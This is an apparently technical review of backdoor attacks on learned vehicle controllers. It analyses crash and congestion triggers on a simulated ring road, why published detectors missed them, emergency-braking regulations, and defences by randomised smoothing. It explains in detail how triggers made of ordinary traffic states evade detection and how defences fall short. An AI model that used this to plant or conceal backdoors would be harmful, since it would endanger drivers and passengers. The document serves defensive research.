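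The clean controller also had little room. Braking at a steady 0.98 m/s² would use 2.02 of the 2.08 metres, leaving about 6 centimetres. The clean car may have braked harder a moment later or changed lanes, so the real margin could have been larger. Still, this is a weaker baseline than the single-lane run, where the clean car had plenty of space left.

After the crash, the two cars block their lane, stopping all traffic behind them, and stop-and-go waves form in the other lane. The paper doesn't explain these waves, but it had already shown that both lanes develop them without a learned controller, and the crash stopped the car that had been calming both lanes. Wang and colleagues report only one run on this two-lane ring, so the success rate of 20 out of 20 doesn't extend to it.

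A tester who looked for controllers that speed up towards an obstacle would probably dismiss the 0.09 m/s² in the two-lane case as noise. A better test compares each command with $a_{\min}$ and flags states where the car needs to brake firmly and doesn't. This test would clearly flag both crashes, and it wouldn't require a clean controller for comparison. The formula assumes that the leader keeps its speed, so the test would miss a controller that brakes too weakly behind a car that is still slowing down.

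### Does weight regularisation remove it?

The controller's network has far more capacity than the task needs. Wang and colleagues considered whether overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely, had made their controller easy to attack. They trained another version with $\ell_2$ regularisation, which penalises large weights. Written in its standard form, each training step becomes

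$$\theta_{k+1} = (1-\nu\lambda)\,\theta_k + \nu\,G_k,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $G_k$ is the direction that improves the expected reward, $\nu$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, here $10^{-4}$. The factor in front shrinks every weight slightly, so that only weights with a steady use stay large. The regularised controller still cleared the traffic waves. Wang and colleagues then planted the backdoor in it, and the car crashed again, while the regularised clean controller braked and avoided the collision.

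The crash time reported for this run doesn't quite fit the speeds and gap. Wang and colleagues report the crash at 175 seconds. At 174 seconds, the automated car was moving at 3.3834 m/s, 2.7818 metres behind a leader moving at 2.2000 m/s. The closing speed was 1.18 m/s, so at constant speeds the cars would have met after 2.35 seconds. If the automated car had accelerated at 0.78 m/s², as commanded in the main run, they would have met after 1.55 seconds. An impact after exactly one second requires an acceleration of about 3.2 m/s², four times that command.

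Rounding could explain this. If both times are cut off to whole seconds, the two events could be almost two seconds apart, and an ordinary malicious acceleration would fit the figures. The leader might also have braked further after 174 seconds. Wang and colleagues don't give the automated car's acceleration, so the figures aren't enough to confirm either explanation. The crash shows that a backdoor can work in a regularised controller, but not whether regularisation weakened the malicious command.

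The test also used quite a weak penalty. With the step size of $10^{-6}$ that Wang and colleagues report for their training, the formula shrinks the weights by one part in ten billion at each step, or only 0.1% over ten million steps. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps, so the actual effect may have been larger. It is also unclear whether the penalty still applied during the retraining on poisoned examples, when it would have had to counter the backdoor. A stronger penalty at that stage might work better, though perhaps it would make ordinary driving worse.

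### What about the emergency brake?

Most new cars have automatic emergency braking, which should prevent this kind of crash. It detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes, whatever the driver or the cruise control is doing. As with a hand-written override, a backdoor cannot affect it as long as it works independently of the learned controller.

Wang and colleagues describe no such system in their simulation. SUMO has a built-in check that can hold a vehicle to a safe speed, but the collision implies that the check was switched off or didn't apply to the automated car. Their experiments therefore show what a backdoored controller does when nothing can override its commands.

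A simple safeguard would probably have prevented all three crashes. The 6-second override on Lichtlé and colleagues' highway controller would have acted in each one, because the time to collision was already below 2.5 seconds. An emergency brake that acted later could also have worked, but in the main run it would have had to act within about 0.8 seconds of the first wrong command, assuming a deceleration of 6 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road). A person supervising the car probably couldn't react that fast, but an electronic system could, although real brakes need part of that time to build up pressure.

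The trigger consists of real speeds and distances, so the controller and the emergency brake both receive accurate data. An attack that falsified the sensor readings could mislead both.

#### What the rules require at 14 km/h

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 requires automatic emergency braking to operate at any speed above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent. This is according to the August 2026 version of *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in eCFR, an online edition of the federal regulations without official legal status. The automated cars in the three crashes were driving at between 12 and 14 km/h, just above the lower limit, so the requirement would cover them.

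The standard's track tests don't include a situation like these crashes. In the tests with a slower car ahead, the tested car drives at 40 km/h or more. In those with a braking car ahead, it starts at 50 or 80 km/h, at least 12 metres behind. The nearest match is the approach to a stopped car, which is tested at speeds from 10 to 80 km/h. To pass at 14.4 km/h, a vehicle has to remove more than twice the speed difference of the main crash run. But the test begins five seconds before impact, with about 20 metres of clear road, whereas the backdoored car had 2.17 metres. Passing is therefore good evidence that the brakes are strong enough, but weaker evidence that the system would recognise the danger in time in dense traffic.

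Under the August 2026 text, manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that an industry association challenged the rule in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since February 2025. According to the press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, moved in November 2026 to postpone the deadline to September 2031. Despite the headline, the extension is still only a proposal.

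The delay matters less for these crashes than it may seem, because automatic emergency braking is already standard on almost all light-duty vehicles, according to the regulator's administrator. Preliminary tests found problems at high speed and in low light, but the ring-road crashes happen at the speed of a slow cyclist. The same equipment would have more difficulty preventing crashes caused by a backdoor in a highway controller.

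The international counterpart, *UN Regulation No. 152* (2021), sets its limits by relative speed. In good conditions on a dry road, a car approaching a stationary or steadily moving vehicle at a relative speed of 10 to 40 km/h must avoid the collision. In the main run, the closing speed was 6.3 km/h when the fault began and about 9.2 km/h at impact, just below the 10 km/h threshold. A system that can prevent a collision at 10 km/h would very likely prevent one at 6 km/h, but the limits don't require it.

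#### Where the brake would not help

Emergency brakes have a threshold because they would stop cars on an open road if they reacted too readily. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, mentions a US investigation into 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle ahead, sometimes to a complete stop in the travel lane. On a crowded ring, one such stop could start a traffic wave. A system for dense traffic therefore has to tolerate short gaps and small closing speeds, which are also the conditions of the crash trigger.

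The US standard doesn't require automatic emergency braking to work below 10 km/h, and cars in stop-and-go traffic spend much of their time at such speeds. A collision at these speeds would do less damage, but it could still support an insurance claim and block a lane. Automatic emergency braking also doesn't protect against the congestion attack.

The gap is more serious when the car drives itself. The UN regulation allows a manufacturer to suspend the emergency brake, or change how it reacts, while an automated driving function controls the car's speed. The vehicle must then avoid collisions at least as well as the emergency brake does during manual driving. The US standard also lets manufacturers deactivate the emergency brake when another vehicle system would interfere with it, although it's unclear whether an automated driving system would qualify.

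Under the UN provision, a manufacturer could rely on the automated driving system to avoid collisions by itself. If a learned controller does that job, the safeguard and the backdoor are in the same network, and approval tests are unlikely to enter the trigger region. Anyone relying on emergency braking to defend against a crash backdoor should therefore check that it stays active during automated driving and that its braking command doesn't pass through the learned controller.

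## What detectors found in backdoored controllers

A manufacturer would rather find a backdoor before selling the car than rely on an emergency brake, which acts only once the controller has gone wrong. To see whether existing methods could find their own backdoor, Wang and colleagues measured how unusual its trigger states were compared with genuine traffic and ran two published detectors, but none of these checks picked out the triggers. Other researchers have had more success with detectors made for reinforcement learning, though mostly on games.

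### A screen for unusual traffic states

The simplest screen flags training states with a large Mahalanobis distance from the average, the measure that Wang and colleagues used to show how ordinary their triggers were. For a state $x$ it is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\bar{x})},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average genuine state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much speeds and spacings vary and how they vary together. A deviation counts for less in a quantity that varies a lot anyway. It counts for more if it breaks a pattern, such as a wide gap in slow traffic, which is usually dense.

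To build the screen, a defender first converts vehicle positions into spacings, because averaging the positions from two possible traffic states can produce an impossible one. The defender then computes the distance for every genuine state, sets a threshold that includes about 99% of them, and flags anything beyond it. The ring-road threshold was 26.98, and the trigger centres were at 15.48 for the congestion attack and 8.8 for the crash attack, so the screen would not flag either.

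These figures are probably squared distances. If the average and covariance come from the same data as the distances, the squared distances must average three, the number of quantities measured. But if 1% of the states had a distance of 26.98 or more, they alone would add at least 7.3 to that average. Taking square roots gives a threshold of 5.2 and trigger distances of 3.9 and 3.0, which are possible. Wang and colleagues may instead have estimated the covariance from other data. The triggers fall below the threshold either way, because squaring doesn't change the order of the distances.

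A lower threshold would cause more false alarms. At 99%, the screen already flags about 800 of the 80,000 genuine states, as many as there were planted examples.

The bigger problem is that the distance leaves out the acceleration paired with each state. In the congestion attack, the traffic state is fairly ordinary and only the braking is wrong. To catch the attack, a screen would have to compare each acceleration with those recorded in similar states, which Wang and colleagues did not try.

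### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

The two published detectors examine the network's hidden layers. A backdoored network has to respond differently to its trigger, so trigger states might produce unusual values there.

For spectral signatures, the defender feeds every training example through the network and records the hidden-layer values $h_i$. The next step is to find the direction $v$ in which these values vary most and to score each example by how far it lies along that direction:

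$$s_i = \left| v^{\top}(h_i - \bar{h}) \right|.$$

If the poisoned examples form a separate group, they should have the highest scores, and the defender can remove them. With an image classifier, the defender analyses each class separately. A controller has no classes, so Wang and colleagues split the examples into accelerations and decelerations and analysed each set. For both attacks, the poisoned examples' scores fell within the range of the genuine examples' scores.

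Genuine traffic on this ring may vary too much for the method to work. If the data include both stop-and-go and steady traffic, the direction of greatest variation could separate slow cars from fast ones and have little to do with the trigger. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't report what the direction represents.

Activation clustering failed to separate the trigger samples from the genuine ones. The method broke down the values from the last hidden layer into statistically independent components, then used k-means to sort the samples into two groups, one of which would ideally contain the triggers. K-means assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.

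A defender doesn't know which samples are triggers and needs some other sign that two groups are real. Activation clustering uses the silhouette score. For each sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the samples in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. The score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over all samples, and values near 1 mean two compact, well-separated groups. Poisoned data should score much higher than genuine data. Wang and colleagues report 0.74 for genuine and 0.75 for poisoned data.

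The score for genuine data is already high, so genuine driving forms two clear groups without any triggers, perhaps braking and accelerating. The score is an average over the whole dataset. If the poisoned set was the genuine data plus 800 triggers, and the two groups stayed the same, the triggers could have changed the score by only about 0.02, however odd they looked. We can therefore learn little about the triggers from the near-identical scores. The groups are better evidence, because Wang and colleagues knew which samples were triggers and could check which group each one fell into.

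Two general-purpose detection methods, both from 2018, failed on the single-lane controller. The attack's designers did not run either method on the two-lane controller, and they don't describe any attempt to adapt the clustering to traffic data, for instance by allowing more than two groups. They conclude that state-of-the-art defences are unsuitable for attacks like theirs, but their tests leave open whether a detector designed for this controller would fail too.

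Both methods also need the poisoned examples, which a customer who buys a finished network doesn't have.

### Why image detectors do not carry over

Neural Cleanse, ABS and STRIP are well-known detectors for image classifiers. Wang and colleagues did not run them, because these detectors rely on features of images and classes that a traffic controller doesn't have.

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to any image. A label is suspicious if a sticker-sized change is enough for it but not for the others. A controller has no labels to search through because it outputs an acceleration on a continuous scale. A defender could divide the scale into bands and search for a change that always causes hard braking, but the search would also succeed on a clean controller. Unlike a sticker, which doesn't change what a stop sign means,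 a change in speed or gap changes the correct acceleration. For example, any good controller brakes hard when the gap is one metre and the leader is stopped.

STRIP blends an incoming image with several others and classifies the blends. The predictions vary for a normal image but tend to stay the same for one with a trigger, because the trigger is still visible in the blends. Blending traffic states doesn't preserve the trigger in this way. Halfway between the centre of the congestion trigger and the ring's steady traffic, the automated car drives at 3.87 m/s, about 8.7 metres behind a leader at 3.58 m/s, which is another traffic state with its own correct acceleration. STRIP also measures variation by the entropy of the predicted classes, and a controller doesn't predict classes.

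ABS stimulates individual neurons and checks whether one label comes to dominate. In a controller, stimulating a neuron normally raises or lowers the acceleration, so such a change doesn't indicate a backdoor. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) adds that in regression models, which output a number, the backdoor depends on all the neurons of the feature layer together, so a search for a few compromised neurons is likely to fail.

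Wang and colleagues (2023) also name continuous inputs and outputs as the obstacle, and then try input noise as a defence. But a continuous output doesn't rule out detection. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* introduces DRMGuard, a detector that searches for triggers in a way that suits continuous outputs. It worked consistently on two tasks and four datasets, all with image inputs.

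A method from finance is closer to the traffic case because its inputs aren't images. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (Li, Kesidis and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that price financial derivatives. Its defence follows the gradient of the network's error to inputs where the error peaks. A peak is suspicious if the error is large despite many nearby training examples, since a network should be accurate where it has plenty of data.

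To measure the error, the defender needs a trustworthy source of correct answers. This can be a slow numerical solver for derivatives, and it could be the minimum-braking formula for the crash attack. The congestion attack is harder because no simple formula gives the acceleration that keeps traffic smooth. A defender would need to compare the controller with a clean one, or at least with a hand-written one such as FollowerStopper.

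### Removing the trigger from the input

Most detectors for reinforcement learning come from research on games. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti et al., 2022) proposes one that cleans the inputs to the agent (the program that plays) and leaves the agent itself unchanged. The defender collects states from an environment without triggers and works out the directions in which they vary. A filter then keeps only those directions in each new state. This removes any trigger that lies outside them, such as a white square in a corner of the screen that is normally black, before the state reaches the agent. The paper's guarantee holds only for triggers of this kind.

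In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested the filter on the Atari game Breakout. With 32,768 clean samples and 20,000 directions, it removed the white square trigger and the agent played normally. It did not remove a second trigger, a missing tile in the wall of bricks, because missing tiles are part of the game. The computation also took several days, longer than training the agent.

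The filter can do even less on the ring road, where the controller has only three inputs and ordinary traffic varies in all of them. Keeping all three directions leaves the inputs unchanged, and dropping any of them discards information the controller needs to drive safely.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to learned programs that manage mobile radio networks. It uses 2,048 clean states by default and reports full recovery even with eight. It also assumes that the trigger lies outside the normal directions, so this result doesn't apply to triggers made of ordinary traffic.

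### Watching the network's activity

After the filter failed, Vyas and colleagues built their own detector. They trained an agent to cross a small grid while avoiding lava. The trigger was a cross made of lava squares. It resembles a traffic trigger more than a white square does, because it combines ordinary parts of the game in a rare way.

The detector records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without triggers and sets a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. In a new episode, it counts the neurons outside their range and raises an alarm if there are too many. The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without one.

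Activation clustering, which failed on the ring, also uses neuron activity, but it has to find the poisoned samples in a mixture, whereas Vyas and colleagues first learn from clean data what is normal. Their result shows that hidden-layer values can reveal a trigger made of ordinary parts, at least in this game. It is not known whether they would do so in the ring controller.

The 92% is probably optimistic. Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of ranges with 80 alarm thresholds each, and needed episodes with the trigger to know which of the 720 combinations was best. A real defender would have to choose a combination without those episodes.

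False alarms would also be a nuisance in a car. If one drive in 1,000 contained a trigger and the rates stayed the same, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms for every real one. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person after an alarm, but that would be too slow for the crash attack. An automatic switch to a hand-written controller might be fast enough, provided the detector checks each moment separately rather than whole episodes.

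Newer detectors work while the agent is running. *PolicyGuard* (2026) flags individual time steps at which a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, is unusually uncertain, and it doesn't need the network's weights. The paper compares it with methods including SHINE, a 2024 method for shielding agents from backdoors. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) monitors the agent's behaviour for drift. Researchers tested both on games, where a few wrong moves rarely matter as much as two thirds of a second of wrong driving.

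A detector can also learn to recognize backdoors from many example models. The US agency IARPA and the standards institute NIST ran the TrojAI challenge, which used 300 agents from a similar lava game. According to Vyas and colleagues, Acharya and colleagues (2023) did well in it by measuring how much small changes in each input affect an agent's predictions. Vyas and colleagues consider this approach impractical for users because it requires so many trained models. That objection is weaker for the ring controller because its network is small. A manufacturer or test laboratory could probably train hundreds of clean and backdoored versions, though a detector trained on known attacks might miss a new one.

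### Searching for the trigger

A defender who can provoke a trigger in a simulator doesn't need to wait for it to appear. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for two-player games in which simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants" race or wrestle. The backdoored player falls over or gives up when its opponent makes certain movements. As in the traffic attacks, the trigger is another participant's behaviour.

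PolicyCleanse trains a new opponent that earns reward whenever the suspect agent loses reward. The opponent moves for 10 steps (40 in the ant game), then stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect's rewards, because a triggered agent may take a while to fail. In the humanoid games, a fall counts as a detection. In the ant game, the loss of reward has to be an extreme outlier compared with the agent's normal results. The defender repeats the search from many random starting conditions and calls the agent backdoored if any search succeeds.

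Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each game and classified all of them correctly when they ran enough searches. Single searches often failed. After 2,000 training rounds, a single search had a success rate of at least 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, a defender would need about 38 independent searches for a 99% chance of finding the trigger. In another experiment, three searches were enough and one search achieved about 80% in three of the games, so those agents were probably easier cases. A run of 1,000 rounds took about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

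In three of the four settings, the clean agents used networks without memory of earlier steps, unlike the backdoored agents. The perfect score may therefore partly reflect a difference in robustness between the two types of network. A fairer test would compare agents with the same type of network, as the ring-road experiments do.

PolicyCleanse can also repair an agent. The defender replaces the bad actions in the recorded failures with better ones, then retrains the agent on a mixture of corrected and normal games. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often than agents repaired by ordinary fine-tuning. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) also searches for harmful opponent moves, using Monte Carlo planning to simulate many possible continuations of the game. It then steers the agent away from the harmful outcomes during play instead of retraining it.

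Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, search for the trigger through the value network, which estimates future reward. In most backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning, the attacker rewards the agent for misbehaving when the trigger is present. The value network then learns to expect a high reward there. BIRD looks for a small change to the input that raises this expectation, adds the change to the input at every step, and measures what the agent actually earns:

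$$\phi = \frac{\bar{\eta}_{\text{with change}} - \bar{\eta}_{\text{without change}}}{\eta_{\max}},$$

where $\bar{\eta}$ is the average true reward and $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference. A clean agent should do about as well as before or better. If $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower, BIRD classifies the agent as backdoored. Chen and colleagues tested it in ten environments against three kinds of attack and describe the detection as nearly perfect.

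Retraining a backdoored agent on the recovered trigger often left it vulnerable to the real one, because the two were not identical. BIRD therefore also resets the neurons that the recovered trigger activates most, and penalises any loss of normal performance during retraining. In a later comparison in *BehaviorGuard*, Breakout agents repaired with BIRD averaged 478 points without the trigger and 404 with it. The original agent averaged 445 without the trigger. All three averages have standard deviations above 120 points, so the differences between them may mean little, but the trigger clearly no longer ruined the agent's play.

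BIRD would probably miss the ring-road backdoors. Wang and colleagues left the reward unchanged and don't mention retraining the value network, so that network probably contains no trace of the trigger. BIRD's search also favours small, compact image patches, which have no equivalent in a controller whose inputs are two speeds and a distance.

| Method | Tested on | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
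| Input filter (Bharti and colleagues) | Atari games | Clean states, no weights |
| *ORAN-DEFEND* | Radio-network control | Clean states, no weights |
| Neuron ranges (Vyas and colleagues) | Grid game | Clean simulator and weights |
| *PolicyGuard* | Games, including Atari | No weights |
| PolicyCleanse (Guo and colleagues) | Two-player simulated games | Simulator with rewards; the weights only for repair |
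| BIRD (Chen and colleagues) | Ten simulated environments | Clean simulator, policy network and value network |

None of these tests involved a vehicle controller. PolicyCleanse looks like the easiest method to adapt, because a traffic simulator already includes a driver ahead who can act as the opponent. The search should be much easier than for a humanoid, because that driver chooses only an acceleration at each step, whereas a humanoid's controller chooses 17 numbers.

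Scoring would be harder than in the games, where a clean agent doesn't fall over just because its opponent moves oddly. On a single-lane ring, a leader who stops causes a jam whatever the car behind does, so a search that rewards jams would soon find one behind a clean controller too. For the crash attack, the defender could count only collisions that ordinary braking would have prevented. For the congestion attack, they could replay each manoeuvre with a hand-written controller in the same car and look for cases where the suspect controller makes the wave much worse. The leader would also have to resume steady driving after the manoeuvre, since standing still, as the opponent does in PolicyCleanse, would block the road.

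## Adding noise to the inputs to cancel the backdoor

A defender who can't find a trigger may still be able to make it harmless. In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues tried this against their own group's crash attack. They added random noise to the controller's inputs, chosen to disturb the trigger much more than it disturbs ordinary driving. The method doesn't change the network's weights, so a customer with a finished controller and a traffic simulator could use it without the training data.

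### Averaging over nearby traffic states

The defence relies on randomised smoothing. At each step, the software makes many copies of the measured traffic state, adds a different random error to each, runs the controller on all of them and applies the average acceleration:

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+\varepsilon_i).$$

Here $x$ is the measured state, $f$ is the original controller, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$, and $n$ is the number of copies. If the trigger region is small, most copies fall outside it, where the controller behaves normally, so the normal commands outweigh the malicious ones.

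Suppose, as an invented example, that a controller's only input is the gap. It brakes at 1 m/s² whenever the gap is around 2 metres, but a backdoor makes it accelerate at 0.4 m/s² between 1.8 and 2.0 metres. Without smoothing, a car that measures a gap of 1.9 metres accelerates. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, about 68% of the noisy copies stay inside the trigger region and the average command is −0.04 m/s², so the car barely brakes. With a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, only about 20% stay inside and the car brakes at 0.72 m/s².

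More noise isn't always better, because averaging also blurs the controller's responses to normal traffic. A car that should brake hard at a gap of one metre and gently at three will brake with a force somewhere in between if the noise mixes the two situations.

### Choosing the noise

Wang and colleagues gave each noise setting a score, $r_1/r_2$. The numerator measures how stable the traffic is:

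$$r_1 = \frac{\text{mean speed}}{\text{standard deviation of speed}}.$$

When traffic on the ring has a mean speed of 3.8 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, $r_1$ is 19. A jam lowers the mean and raises the deviation, so $r_1$ drops quickly. The denominator $r_2$ measures how sensitive the smoothed controller still is to triggers.

Scoring each noise setting requires a traffic simulation, so trying every setting would be slow. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the score from the noise setting, then used random sampling to find the setting with the highest predicted score. They chose standard deviations of 0.1 for the car's own speed, 0.1 for the leader's speed and 0.4 for position. These values are on a normalised scale, not in physical units.

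The search therefore settled on more noise for position than for speed. This is plausible for a ring, where calm traffic depends on cars matching each other's speeds and some error in the gap probably does less damage. Isotropic noise has the same standard deviation for every input, so it can't be larger for position than for speed. Wang and colleagues compared their choice with isotropic and uniform noise, and also tried noise with a non-zero mean, which could, for instance, make every gap look shorter than it is and so make the car more cautious.

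Because the score is a ratio, smoother traffic can make up for a stronger response to the trigger. If both $r_1$ and $r_2$ double, the score stays the same. A high score doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is harmless, so a defender should check the triggered behaviour separately.

### Does the car still crash?

With the chosen noise, the malicious accelerations shrank significantly, while accelerations in genuine traffic stayed roughly the same size. The smoothed controller still removed the stop-and-go waves. Wang and colleagues conclude that it can "neutralize all trigger samples".

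Neutralising the trigger of a crash attack should mean that the car no longer crashes. As in the original crash runs, this requires the car to brake as well as stop accelerating. The trigger region in the 2023 paper is centred on 3.8 m/s for the automated car, 2.2 m/s for the leader and a gap of 1.9 metres, with a malicious acceleration of 0.42 m/s². If the leader keeps its speed, the cars collide after 1.04 seconds. If smoothing cancels the malicious acceleration completely and the automated car also holds its speed, they collide after 1.19 seconds. Avoiding the crash takes a steady deceleration of at least 0.67 m/s², by the minimum-braking formula used for the original runs.

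The paper's text does not give the smoothed accelerations for the triggers, so the claim that the defence neutralises all of them is unconfirmed in the sense that matters for safety.

Whether the noise dilutes the backdoor enough depends on how hard the controller brakes in neighbouring states. Suppose the controller accelerates at 0.42 m/s² inside the trigger region and brakes at 2.98 m/s² outside it, as the clean controller did in the main single-lane crash run. The average then provides enough braking if no more than about 68% of the noisy copies fall inside the region. If the controller brakes at only 0.98 m/s² outside, like the clean two-lane controller, the limit drops to about 22%.

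The command also changes as the cars get closer, so a smoothed controller that starts braking too gently can recover by braking harder, but it has little time. After half a second at constant speed, the gap is down to 1.1 metres and the minimum braking needed to avoid a collision has risen to 1.16 m/s². A tester should therefore simulate the whole approach and count collisions, starting from many different traffic conditions as in the original attack.

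Very short gaps are also a problem because, if the position noise is wide enough, some copies will have a negative gap, meaning that the two cars overlap. The network has no training examples of such states, so its output for them could be almost anything, but that output is still included in the average.

### Guessing the attacker's trigger

A defender needs triggers to measure sensitivity to them, but a real defender doesn't know which ones the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues estimated the triggers with the method from *Stop-and-Go*, which picks suitable states based on simulated traffic. A defender can do this without the poisoned data but has to guess the attacker's aim correctly. The published test is close to a best case for the defense, because the defender drew the estimated triggers the same way the attacker drew the real ones.

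Wang and colleagues tested the defence only against the crash attack and only on one ring. The congestion trigger lies in a different part of the input range, with a gap of over 12 metres, so noise chosen for the crash trigger might not cancel it.

Smoothing might work better against the congestion attack. If 20% of the noisy copies in the published congestion run fell inside the trigger region, the average of the malicious and clean commands would be about −0.28 m/s². Braking this slight is nearly correct with 13 metres of free road but leads to a collision when there are only 1.9 metres. It could still start a wave if the drivers behind amplified it enough.

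The method also assumes that the trigger region is narrow compared with the noise, which research on images gives some reason to doubt. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) made 250 noisy copies of each test image and measured how much the predicted class varied. It varied less for images with a working trigger than for clean images, and least for the most reliable backdoors, so noise rarely switched the backdoor off.

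The finding may not apply to the ring controller. A patch of pixels stays recognisable under moderate noise, whereas noise on two speeds and a position can move the state out of the trigger region. But that region covers a range of states, and the network may have learned a wider range than the poisoned examples covered. A defender would have to measure its extent by running the controller on many states around each suspected trigger.

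### What a certified bound covers

Randomised smoothing can come with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) covers models that output a number. It looks for the largest radius $R$ such that any input change of size $R$ or less moves the smoothed output by no more than a chosen tolerance. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) applies such bounds to models that predict where people will walk.

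For a controller whose output always lies between $l$ and $u$, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input, the standard bound is

$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right)\;\le\;\tilde f(x+\delta)\;\le\; l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is any change to the input of size $R$ or less, $q = (\tilde f(x)-l)/(u-l)$ is the position of the smoothed output within its range, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As an invented example, take a range of −3 to 1.5 m/s² and a smoothed command to brake at 1 m/s². For changes up to half the size of the noise, the certificate guarantees only that the command stays between about −1.8 and −0.1 m/s². At the weak end of that range, the car would still hit its leader in the crash scenario.

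This certificate protects against falsified inputs but does not protect against a tampered network. The bound compares the smoothed controller's behaviour at nearby states, so a backdoored controller can satisfy it by giving similar wrong commands at all of those states.

The same limitation applies to most certificates for reinforcement learning. *CROP* (2021) and *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calculate a minimum total reward for a smoothed agent whose inputs an attacker can alter. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains tighter bounds. In its experiments, more noise made the agent more robust, but too much lowered its reward.

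In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) found that earlier smoothed agents performed much worse in normal operation and were hardly more robust than unsmoothed ones. Developers had usually added the noise only after training. Sun and colleagues instead trained agents with the noise, and for continuous actions they replaced the average output with the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect.

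Taking the median instead of the mean would remove the backdoor in the invented example either completely or not at all. With the wider noise, 80% of the copies produce braking at 1 m/s², so the median is braking at 1 m/s², compared with a mean of 0.72. With the narrower noise, most copies are inside the trigger region, so the median is the malicious acceleration of 0.4 m/s². Sun and colleagues developed the median method for falsified inputs and did not test it against backdoors.

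They also showed that testing with a standard attack can make smoothing look safer than it is. In the Atari game Freeway, one of their smoothed agents scored 34 points without an attack and 32 under a standard attack, but only 6.6 under an attack adapted to the smoothing. For agents with continuous actions, which are closer to a vehicle controller, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of attack.

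### Noise during training

A certificate against backdoors has to account for tampered training data. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) took a first step for classifiers and found that smoothing could provide such a certificate in theory, but that existing methods had limited effect. *RAB* (2020) also adds noise to the training set, making many noisy copies and training a separate classifier on each. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) also smooths training and prediction together. Both methods are for classifiers and require the defender to do the training, so they don't help a customer who receives a finished controller from an attacker.

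Certificates also exist for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data. *COPA* (2022), which cites the ring-road attack, certifies policies trained on poisoned data. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between guarantees for the reward and for single actions. The reward guarantee has the form

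$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge \underline{J}_r \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta,$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is an agent trained on data with up to $r$ poisoned examples, $J$ is its expected total reward and $\underline{J}_r$ is the guaranteed minimum. To cover the ring-road attacks, $r$ would have to be at least 800, the number of planted examples in the congestion attack. Even then, a reward guarantee would be of little use, because the backdoored ring controller earned almost as much as the clean one in ordinary traffic and could easily meet the minimum. A guarantee for single actions would be more relevant, since both attacks depend on a wrong command in a particular state.

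*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) reports tests of two training-time defences for learned driving agents against backdoors triggered by the movements of several vehicles. Smoothing the recorded vehicle paths before training weakened the backdoor somewhat when the planted action was sudden braking, but less when it was a turn. The paper suggests that turning requires coordinating speed and steering, which path smoothing may not handle well. DP-SGD, which limits how much each training example can influence the network and adds noise to the weight updates, did not meaningfully reduce crashes.

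## Triggers made of manoeuvres

Each trigger that Wang and colleagues used on the ring consists of two speeds and a gap at one moment. Later researchers planted backdoors that respond to how nearby vehicles move over several seconds, for example when a car cuts in, holds its speed briefly and leaves the lane again. Each moment of such a manoeuvre can look ordinary, which makes the backdoor harder for a tester to detect. It is also harder to plant, because the controller has to learn to recognise a whole sequence.

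### A policy with memory

In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) attacked a simulated driving policy that chooses one of five actions at each step: turn left, turn right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The policy receives seven numbers for its own car and seven for each of six vehicles ahead, covering position, speed, heading and whether the vehicle is visible.

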